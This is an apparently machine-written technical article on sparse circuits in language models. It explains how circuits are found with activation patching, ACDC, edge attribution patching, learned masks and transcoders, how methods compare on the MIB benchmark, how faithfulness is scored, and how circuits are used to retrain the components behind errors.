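# Sparse circuits in language models: whether they explain abilities and errors, and how they are used to repair errors

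## What a circuit is, and what is claimed for it

A circuit is a small part of a language model's internal computation that produces one particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or adding two numbers. The search for circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to infer a neural network's algorithm from its weights and intermediate values. Researchers first used circuits to explain what models can do. Some now also look for a small set of components behind a recurring mistake and retrain only those.

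### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It writes longer text by picking a token, appending it and running again. Almost all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, which is a plain two-step network).

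At each token position the model holds a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, which begins as an encoding of the token. Every block reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step at layer $i$ as

$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)},$$

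where $\mathbf{a}$ is the output of attention and $\mathbf{m}$ the output of the MLP. The running sum $\mathbf{r}$ is the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix, which gives one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 makes one token about 35 times as likely as the other.

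An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, and only these heads move information between token positions. Each head computes a query from the current position, and a key and a value vector from that position and each earlier one. How well the query matches each key determines that position's weight, and the head adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. Researchers say a head "attends to" a token when that token's weight is large.

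The MLP block works on each position separately. In the Llama and Qwen models, which most recent repair studies use, it has three weight matrices: gate, up and down. The gate and up matrices turn the stream's vector into a longer list of values, the activations of the MLP's neurons, and the down matrix turns that list back into a vector of the stream's length. An MLP row is one row of any of these matrices. Row $j$, with weights $\mathbf{w}_j$, takes the input $\mathbf{h}$ and returns the single number $\mathbf{w}_j^{\top}\mathbf{h}$. A gate or up row feeds one neuron, while a down row sets one coordinate of the vector the block adds to the stream.

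Because every block adds to a common sum, any component's output reaches every later component directly. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, make this explicit by writing the output of component $i$ as

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\Big),$$

with $y_0$ the initial encoding. An experimenter can swap the term $y_j$ for something else in the input of component $i$ alone, and leave it as it was for all the others. This is what gives a meaning to drawing the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge for each direct route from one component's output to another's input. How finely to draw the graph is a choice. A node can be a whole MLP block or a single neuron, and many studies split each head into separate nodes for its query, key, value and output.

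### Ablation and patching on one sentence

Most of the techniques are easiest to see on indirect object identification, a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The prompt is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 small is an OpenAI model from 2019 with about 120 million weights and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

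Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. This measure compares only the two names. Among all the words the model could produce, the right name had a mean probability of only 49%. The model's accuracy was also lower than 99.3% on other versions of the task, with other scoring. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measured 92%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured 79.7%.

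Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative and seeing how the answer changes. The crudest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant, which zeroing also removes. They instead used the head's average output over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. This average keeps the information that the head is passing on a name, but removes which name it is and whether it has appeared before.

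Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure, which on this task goes as follows:

1. Take two prompts that differ in one respect, here the original sentence and the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", whose right answer is "John".
2. Run the model on one prompt and save its internal values.
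3. Run it on the other, but overwrite one component's output with the saved value.
4. Measure how far the logits of "Mary" and "John" have moved, and repeat for every component of interest.

Both prompts have the same grammar and mention the same store and apple, so if patching a component changes the logits, that component is related to which name recurs. What the experiment can find therefore depends on the second prompt. If both prompts mention Mary and John in the same order, patching will miss any component that only detects that the sentence contains names. Mueller and colleagues even say that the altered input largely defines the task.

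### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They used path patching, a variant in which the altered output of a head reaches only chosen later components, and asked at each step which heads fed the ones they had already found. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes. The core of the circuit amounts to a short procedure for finding the name that does not recur:

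- At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position.
- At the last token, "to", S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John" and alter the queries of the next group of heads, which then attend less to "John" (S is for subject).
- Name Mover Heads, also at the last token, attend to the name that is left and raise its logit.

Two further classes, Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads, detect the repetition in another way. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the correct name's logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedges against confident mistakes, but did not test it. Backup Name Mover Heads normally do little copying, but copy the name when an experimenter ablates the regular Name Mover Heads.

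With every other head ablated, the 26 heads kept 87% of the original logit difference. But Wang and colleagues searched only among attention heads and left all the MLP blocks running. When they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads therefore work only together with the MLPs, a large part of the network that the search did not sort into relevant and irrelevant components.

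Still, the account led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by spotting the repeated name, it should make more errors when a sentence repeats both names. Inserting "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses made the model rank the wrong name first in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John there instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

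### The formal definition

Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the graph of the full model and $\mathcal{C}$ a part of it. Take a prompt $x$ and an altered prompt $\tilde{x}$. The full model gives the next-token distribution $p_{\mathcal{G}}(y \mid x)$. The circuit gives $p_{\mathcal{C}}(y \mid x, \tilde{x})$, which one obtains by running the model on $x$ while every edge outside $\mathcal{C}$ carries the value it had on $\tilde{x}$. Circuit discovery is then the problem

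$$\min_{\mathcal{C} \subseteq \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathcal{G}}(y \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\mathcal{C}}(y \mid x,\tilde{x})\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{|\mathcal{C}|}{|\mathcal{G}|} \le \gamma .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. The limit $\gamma$ is the largest share of the model that the circuit may take up. *RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of error repair, states the problem in this form, and Bhaskar and colleagues write the same constraint as a minimum sparsity. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) instead fixes how much performance the circuit may lose and searches for the smallest subgraph within that margin.

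In practice, nobody finds the smallest circuit. A graph with 32,000 edges has $2^{32000}$ subgraphs, too many to check, so every method uses a shortcut, usually an estimate of how much each edge affects the output. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically claim only that their set of components is sufficient, not that it is the smallest.

The objective also scores a subgraph on how well it reproduces the model's behavior on the chosen prompts, whether or not that behavior is correct. A perfect circuit therefore reproduces the model's errors on those prompts. Many studies avoid this issue by choosing tasks on which the model rarely fails.

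### One per cent of what

Published circuits are strikingly small, but the percentages count different things.

| Study | Model and task | Unit | Size of the circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, indirect object | head at a token position | 1.1% |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | CodeLlama-13B, true-or-false expressions | edge | 0.04% of 3.88 million |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, subject–verb agreement | MLP neuron | about 200 neurons |
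| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, failed maths problems | MLP row | 1.40% |

The 1.1% in the top row refers to the same 26-head circuit described above. Those heads are 18% of the 144 in GPT-2 small. The 1.1% is smaller because it counts each head once for every token in the sentence, and a given head matters at only one or two tokens.

Circuits look even smaller when measured in edges, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, and most pairs of components have nothing to do with any one task. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) recovered a circuit in GPT-2 small for completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It had 68 of 32,000 edges, or 0.2%. Keeping a node means keeping all the edges that leave it, so Mueller and colleagues convert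 everything to edges before they compare methods. They count a whole node as all its outgoing edges, and a single coordinate of its output as the corresponding fraction of each of those edges. On that scale, circuits made of whole nodes cannot be as sparse as circuits made of edges, and they scored badly in the benchmark.

Even within one MLP block, the choice of what to count affects circuit size. On the same model and task, Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller when they counted hidden activations instead of output coordinates. They suggest this is because each hidden value passes through its own nonlinear function, which favors keeping separate things in separate neurons, while the output coordinates are mixtures of these values. Liu and colleagues' MLP rows include both kinds, since gate and up rows feed hidden neurons and down rows compute output coordinates.

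Some studies instead count features, which are directions that a separately trained network, usually a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the model's activations. Whoever trains that network chooses the total number of features, and doubling that number would halve the percentage that the same circuit makes up.

For repair, the number of weights in a circuit probably matters most. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and the three MLP matrices in each layer have 32,768 rows in total, so the model has a little over a million MLP rows. A circuit with 1.40% of them has about 14,700 rows, and the shortest rows hold 4,096 weights each. The circuit therefore contains at least 60 million adjustable weights, about half as many as GPT-2 small has in total. That is a small share of the model, but training that many weights could still teach it something new.

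### Three claims

Saying that a behaviour "sits in" a circuit can mean three things. The sufficiency claim is that ablating the rest of the model preserves the behaviour. The necessity claim is that ablating only the circuit changes the behaviour. The trainability claim is that training only the circuit's weights can improve the behaviour. Each claim needs its own experiment, and success in one does not guarantee success in another.

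Wang and colleagues found by accident that components can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. The Name Movers put the right name into the logits, but ablating all of them at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads copied the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda explain such cases with two toy circuits. In the first, a component C works if either A or B works. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back, but removing A alone from an intact run does nothing. In the second, C needs both A and B, so removing either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore overlook real parts of the circuit, and which parts depends on wiring the researcher does not yet know.

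Necessity alone is weak evidence that a component belongs to one behaviour, because ablating a component that the model needs to process any English will also spoil the indirect-object task. The evidence has to include other behaviours that stay intact without the component. Liu and colleagues build this requirement into their definition of an error circuit, a sparse set of units whose suppression corrects the model's failures while its correct answers stay correct. They claim that these units are necessary for the mistakes, but not that the units would produce the mistakes if kept on their own.

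The trainability claim concerns further training of a finished model. Supervised fine-tuning does this with example prompts paired with the desired answers. Each step adjusts the weights to make the tokens of those answers more probable, and in its standard form the method may adjust every weight in the model.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and memory. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$ to add to it, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W$. The correction has few parameters, but it generally changes every row of $W$.

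In circuit-restricted tuning, Liu and colleagues freeze the whole model and learn an unconstrained correction for each selected MLP row, leaving the other rows unchanged.

If training the selected rows improves the answers, those rows were a good enough place to put a correction. The improvement doesn't show that they caused the mistake, because training can give a row a function it never had. A row that played no part in a wrong answer may learn to add something to the residual stream that outweighs that answer. Conversely, a component can take part in a wrong answer without being the best place to repair it. Suppose GPT-2 small answers "John" because the heads that detect the repetition have failed. The Name Movers then copy the wrong name into the logits, and patching will correctly show that the wrong answer runs through them. But they are copying the name they attend to, as they do whenever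 the model is right, so the better place for a repair is further upstream.

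## How circuits are found

Most circuit-finding methods start from three things: a model represented as a graph, a set of prompt pairs (each a clean prompt and an altered, or "corrupted", version), and a metric such as the difference between two logits. The method then scores every edge by how much the metric depends on it, or decides directly which edges to keep. The methods differ mostly in how much computation a score takes, because running a separate experiment for each edge soon becomes too slow.

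### Testing edges one at a time

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small, scores an edge directly. To test the edge from component $u$ to component $v$, it gives $v$, and no other component, the output that $u$ had on the corrupted prompt. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with extending the method from one path to any number of paths.

Each test takes one forward pass, a run of the model from input to output, so patching $k$ components on $n$ prompts takes about $nk$ passes, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* points out.

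ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, automates the backward search that Wang and colleagues did by hand:

1. Start with $H$, a copy of the full graph $G$, and order its components from the output back to the input.
2. At each component $v$, take one incoming edge $w \to v$ and give it its corrupted value.
3. Measure how much further the predictions of $H$ now lie from those of the full model. If

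$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{w \to v\}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau,$$

 remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Repeat for the other incoming edges, then move on to the next component.

The threshold $\tau$ controls the size of the circuit, but only indirectly: the researcher picks $\tau$ and finds out afterwards how many edges survive.

ACDC tests each edge after removing others, so it can catch redundancy that testing each edge separately in the full graph would miss. If two edges are interchangeable, it removes the one it tests first and keeps the other. The result can therefore depend on the order of the tests, and Conmy and colleagues found one case where it did.

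ACDC has other reported weaknesses. When it used the logit difference as its metric, it missed the Negative Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, because these heads lower the right answer's logit and removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros, although zeros are usually the cruder choice.

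### Estimating the effect from gradients

A gradient can replace nearly all of these runs. It gives the rate at which the metric changes when a value changes slightly, and one backward pass, the step that training uses to assign credit to weights, computes it for every component's input at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this idea to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

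$$\mathrm{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L(s),$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the metric $L$ with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt $s$. The score is the change in activation times the gradient. Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair are enough for all the edges, however many there are.

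The formula treats the metric as a straight line, so it is inaccurate where the metric bends. Suppose the output is $\max(0, z-1)$, where $z$ is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input.

- Patching really changes the output from 2 to 0, an effect of $-2$.
- At the clean point the slope is 1, so EAP gives $(0-3) \times 1 = -3$.
- At the corrupted point the slope is 0, so the same formula gives 0, as if the activation had no effect.
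- Between 0 and 3, the slope is 0 for the first third of the way and 1 for the rest. The average slope is $2/3$, and $-3 \times 2/3 = -2$, which is correct.

The last calculation is the idea behind integrated gradients, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined with EAP to make EAP-IG. They slide the model's input from the corrupted to the clean prompt in $m$ steps and average the gradients:

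$$\mathrm{EAP\text{-}IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big).$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, the vectors that enter the first layer. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps are enough. In the toy example, the five steps are at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, where the slopes are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the estimate is $-2.4$.

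Unlike in the toy case, EAP-IG wouldn't be exact in a real transformer even with infinitely many steps, because interpolating the embeddings changes every activation in the model together, whereas patching changes one edge. A variant called EAP-IG-activations interpolates the components' outputs instead, but it has to do so layer by layer, so it takes more computation in deeper models.

EAP-IG also works with more metrics than EAP. For example, the KL divergence from the unpatched model reaches its minimum of zero on the clean prompt. Its gradient there is therefore zero, so EAP would give every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this by using gradients at intermediate points, where they are generally not zero.

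EAP's estimates can be rough. When Syed and colleagues checked them on a small model that completes Python docstrings, the scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects. EAP still matched circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Rough scores can be enough because they only have to separate the important edges from the rest. Syed and colleagues also admit that the hand-made circuits are a doubtful standard. Hanna and colleagues instead compared methods by faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 small, and EAP-IG did as well as EAP or better. Circuits from true patching effects sometimes beat both.

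### Learning which edges to keep

EAP and path patching both score each edge on its own. Mask methods train all the decisions together. They give every edge a number $m_{uv}$ and set the input of component $v$ to

$$\sum_{u} \big( m_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - m_{uv})\, z'_u \big),$$

so that 1 keeps the clean value, 0 puts in the corrupted one, and anything between blends the two. The model's weights stay frozen. Gradient descent adjusts only the masks, with a loss that penalises both departures from the full model's predictions and the number of edges still in use.

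A circuit's masks must be exactly 0 or 1, but gradient descent works by making small changes. Bhaskar and colleagues' method, Edge Pruning, handles this with $L_0$ regularisation. Each edge has a trainable parameter that sets the odds of keeping it. At every training step, the method draws a random mask from a distribution that varies smoothly with this parameter but often gives exactly 0 or 1. The method penalises the expected number of nonzero masks.

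A common alternative is the straight-through estimator. Each edge has a trainable score, which the forward pass rounds to a mask value of 0 (off) or 1 (on). Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so an ordinary gradient would never change the score. The backward pass therefore uses a slope of 1 instead. For example, an edge with a score of 0.55 is on. If the loss has a gradient of 0.8 with respect to the mask and the step size is 0.1, the score falls to 0.47, and the edge is off on the next pass. The estimator is biased because it uses the slope of the loss at one mask value to estimate the loss at the other.

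When every mask is 1, the derivative of the metric with respect to $m_{uv}$ is $(z_u - z'_u)^{\top}\nabla_v L$, which is the EAP score with its sign reversed. With a metric such as the logit difference, mask training therefore starts from the same estimates as EAP, then improves on them by recomputing the gradients as other edges are weakened or removed.

Edge Pruning takes a lot of memory because it stores the output of every earlier component separately, while a normal transformer stores only their sum. Bhaskar and colleagues still ran it on CodeLlama-13B, which is about 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. On four standard tasks in GPT-2 small, Edge Pruning found circuits that were consistently more faithful than those of earlier methods. It also perfectly recovered the known circuits of two compiled transformers.

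Masks that are still fractional after training have to be set to 0 or 1. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a binary search for the cutoff that removes about 98% of edges. This step doesn't guarantee that the remaining edges form an unbroken path from input to output.

Training a mask can also produce a circuit that was not in the network. Conmy and colleagues adapted an older mask method, Subnetwork Probing, and tried it on "reset" networks that lack the ability under study. The method still lowered its loss on them somewhat, and they take this as evidence that it is more prone than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist. The same concern applies to masks that researchers train to repair errors, which two later sections cover.

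### Graphs of learned features

A whole attention head or MLP block often does several unrelated jobs, so an edge between two of them may be hard to interpret. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use features from sparse autoencoders as the nodes. The autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon},$$

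where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ says how active the feature is, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Only a few $f_i$ differ from zero on any one token. The scoring is again a change in activation times a gradient, with integrated gradients where the simple version is too crude. The error $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ gets its own node, since leaving it out would silently delete part of the model's computation.

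Features in different layers still interact through the MLP blocks between them, and those blocks are nonlinear. Transcoders, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used for circuits in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, deal with this by imitating the block itself. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts its output through a wide layer in which few features are active at once. An earlier feature $s$ then writes a fixed vector $\mathbf{d}_s$ into the residual stream, and a later feature $t$ reads the stream through a fixed vector $\mathbf{e}_t$. Leaving attention and normalisation aside, the direct contribution of one to the other is

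$$f_s\,(\mathbf{e}_t^{\top}\mathbf{d}_s).$$

The activation $f_s$ depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the weights.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built on this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which describes attribution graphs. Their cross-layer transcoders let a feature write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. To draw a graph for one prompt, they replace the MLP blocks with these features and add error nodes so that the output stays the same. They then freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, so the researchers can trace a chosen output token back to the words of the prompt. They remove the weak nodes and edges, group the remaining features by hand, and test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original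 model.

Attribution graphs need no corrupted prompt, which helps when nobody knows the right contrast. But they require trained transcoders, each graph covers only one prompt, and because the method freezes the attention weights, the graph doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did. The open-source circuit-tracer library, released in 2025, computes these graphs for open models that already have transcoders, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

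It is unsettled whether learned features are the better unit. In a separate track of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues searched for the parts of a hidden vector that carry a specific variable, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question. In Gemma 2 2B, swapping selected ordinary coordinates of the vector changed the answer as predicted in 82% of cases, averaged across layers, compared with 70% for selected sparse-autoencoder features.

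### From scores to a circuit

Unless a method prunes as it goes, it has so far produced a long list of scored edges. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual next step, which is to average each edge's score over all the prompts and then take the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%. Averaging assumes that the model handles every prompt the same way. When Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks that use different circuits, the procedure returned one circuit that worked for both. They propose sorting the prompts into groups with similar edge scores before averaging.

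Selecting only the highest-scoring edges can leave components with no input or no route to the output, so Hanna and colleagues build the circuit greedily from the output backwards. At each step, they add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. They rank edges by the absolute value of their scores. Using only positive scores would give a circuit that performs better on the task but describes the model less accurately, because it would leave out components that work against the right answer.

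In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, for example, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models decide whether a sentence should continue with a living agent or a lifeless cause. "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" calls for something like a flash. They measured a model's preference as the average logit of 401 to 450 nouns for people, depending on the model, minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things. They kept only the sentence pairs on which the model preferred the right kind of noun both times, so the resulting circuits describe only successful cases. This left a little under half of the 9,532 pairs for each of four models.

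Punzo and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 500 clear-cut pairs per model, built circuits of increasing size, and chose the first that reached 85% faithfulness. Qwen 3 4B needed only 1.74% of its edges, and the other three models needed between 7% and 13%. Measured in edges instead of percentages, the order changes:

| Model | Edges in the chosen circuit | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 86% |
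| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 88% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 92% |

Qwen's circuit is the smallest as a share of the model, but it has more than twice as many edges as Gemma's. Llama's circuit exceeded the target by seven points, probably because the larger sizes tested were far apart. A smaller circuit might also have met the target.

The edges were clearly not arbitrary, since random sets of the same size did far worse and three runs on different prompts gave largely the same circuit. Removing the 20 top-ranked edges from the full model brought faithfulness below 10% in all four. But when Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the expected answers, to named people and things, the circuits picked the right kind of continuation in 5% to 52% of cases, compared with 84% to 94% for the full models.

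### How the methods compare

Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods on fixed prompts and models. Its circuit track covers indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and uses only combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy. For a circuit $\mathcal{C}_k$ that contains a share $k$ of the edges, faithfulness is

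$$f(\mathcal{C}_k) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $\mathcal{N}$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. The benchmark turns this into two scores. The circuit performance ratio, $\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk$, rewards circuits that do the task well, even better than the full model. The circuit–model distance, $\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)|\,dk$, rewards circuits that behave like the full model, and lower is better.

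| Method (CMD) | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Colour questions, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
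| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run |
| Whole nodes, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the tasks. Surprisingly, patching every edge did badly on Qwen, even though it gives the exact effects that EAP only estimates. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Exact patching is so slow that they had to run it on fewer prompts, and the effect of removing one edge may not reliably predict the effect of removing many at once. If the second explanation is right, learned masks should do better, but UGS (uniform gradient sampling), which learns a mask, did not do best either.

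These numbers are a poor measure of how well methods find very small circuits. The integral gives half its weight to circuits with more than 50% of the edges, and circuits with less than 1% can add only about 0.01 to CMD unless their faithfulness falls outside the range from 0 to 1. A method could therefore fail completely at the sizes researchers usually publish and still score close to the best in the table. Arora and colleagues add that the benchmark's nodes are heads and MLP blocks, which are much coarser than the neurons and features many current studies use.

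Later entries improved on the baselines in some cases but not all. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams entered eight methods. One team averaged the scores of three EAP variants with those of Edge Pruning, which it had initialized with EAP-IG scores. That team's paper, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), claims the best overall result on the leaderboard. Arad and colleagues report results for this combination only on GPT-2 small and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it had the highest CPR, 2.43 against 1.85 for EAP-IG, but its CMD of 0.03 was no better than EAP's.

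Another team noticed that an edge's score can be positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others. It recomputed the scores on resampled data and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. This helped on several tasks but did worse on the colour questions in Llama 3.1 8B, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.09 for plain EAP. That task has only 110 training prompts, which may be too few for resampling to separate real effects from noise.

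CircuitKIT, released in July 2026, collects many of these methods in one library. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe thirteen discovery algorithms and have tested six of them across several model families. The library stores every result in the same format and passes it to six kinds of test and seven applications, including pruning, editing and selective fine-tuning. It can also build prompt pairs from a user's own data and check beforehand whether the data suit the method.

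Seth and colleagues tested six algorithms on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They report "recovery", the share of the logit difference that remains when they move everything outside the circuit towards its corrupted value.

| Algorithm | Recovery | Known heads among the top 15 components | Time, with evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 1.00 | 60% | 66 s |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 60% | 87 s |
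| EAP-GP (a curved path in place of the straight one) | 1.00 | 67% | 140 s |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 13% | 3,322 s |
| IBCircuit (learned mask) | 0.49 | 33% | 63 s |
| CD-T (splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts) | 0.89 | 0% | 25 s |

ACDC did poorly partly because the set-up reduced its edges to a fixed number of whole components. CD-T's top fifteen components recovered most of the behaviour, though twelve were MLP blocks and none were known heads. Leaving out the known heads is not necessarily a mistake, since Wang and colleagues did not include MLPs in their search.

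### Why long answers are harder

In nearly all the experiments above, the answer is a single token. The metric compares two possible next tokens, and EAP subtracts the corrupted activations from the clean ones position by position, so both prompts must have the same number of tokens, with the decisive words in the same places. These conditions exclude many examples even when prompts are short. Punzo and colleagues lost over 40% of their 16,305 plausible sentence pairs because the words were not single tokens in all four models. Mueller and colleagues left Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic task because these models tokenize each digit separately. CircuitKIT drops or pads misaligned pairs and checks that answers are one token long.

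A worked solution to a maths problem may run to hundreds of tokens, each generated from the ones before it. If a researcher changes a number in the problem, the model may use a different method and produce a solution of a different length. The activation at position 200 in the corrupted run then has no counterpart in the clean run. Ordinary gradients don't solve this problem, because they cannot pass through the discrete choice of each token.

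Researchers can avoid this by fixing the text of the solution and studying only the final answer, but they may then miss the source of an error. If a model writes "6 × 7 = 48" early on and does everything after that correctly, patching at the final answer will identify the components that carried the 48 forward, just as it identifies the Name Movers when the fault is upstream. To find the fault, researchers have to know which step went wrong and build a prompt pair for that step. Different steps may also use different circuits, so averaging edge scores over a whole solution could produce the mixture that Rai and colleagues found.

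Learned masks are easier to adapt. IBCircuit, for example, needs only clean prompts, and a training loss can cover every token of a written solution in one forward pass. But learned masks are less precise, because most tokens in a solution are ordinary words or copied numbers. A mask that preserves the model's predictions on average may keep many parts of the model unrelated to the step where the reasoning fails.

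## How a circuit is tested against the model

A discovery method returns a circuit whether or not the model has a small mechanism for the task, so the result needs a separate test. Researchers usually test faithfulness first, by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

### The faithfulness score

The most common faithfulness score, which Mueller and colleagues' benchmark also uses, runs from 0 for the model with everything ablated (the empty circuit) to 1 for the full model. If the average logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, −1.0 for the empty circuit and 3.25 for the circuit being tested, that circuit recovers 4.25 of the 5.0 points between empty and full, so its faithfulness is 0.85. The empty circuit's logit difference can be negative if, for example, the replacement values come from prompts with the opposite answer. Wang and colleagues'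 87% for GPT-2 small is a simpler ratio, the circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's, which would be 0.81 in this example.

Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components reduce the model's preference for the right answer. If a circuit leaves out the Negative Name Mover Heads, its logit difference may rise to 4.5, for a score of 1.1. A score below 0 means that the circuit does worse than the empty circuit. This can happen if it keeps heads that lower the logit difference but leaves out those that raise it. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of sentences that are ambiguous partway through, reports scores as far apart as 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for another in a Gemma model.

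An average can also hide large errors. If the denominator is the same on every prompt, a circuit that scores 2.0 on half the prompts and −0.3 on the other half gets 0.85 overall, even though it does not describe the model well on any prompt.

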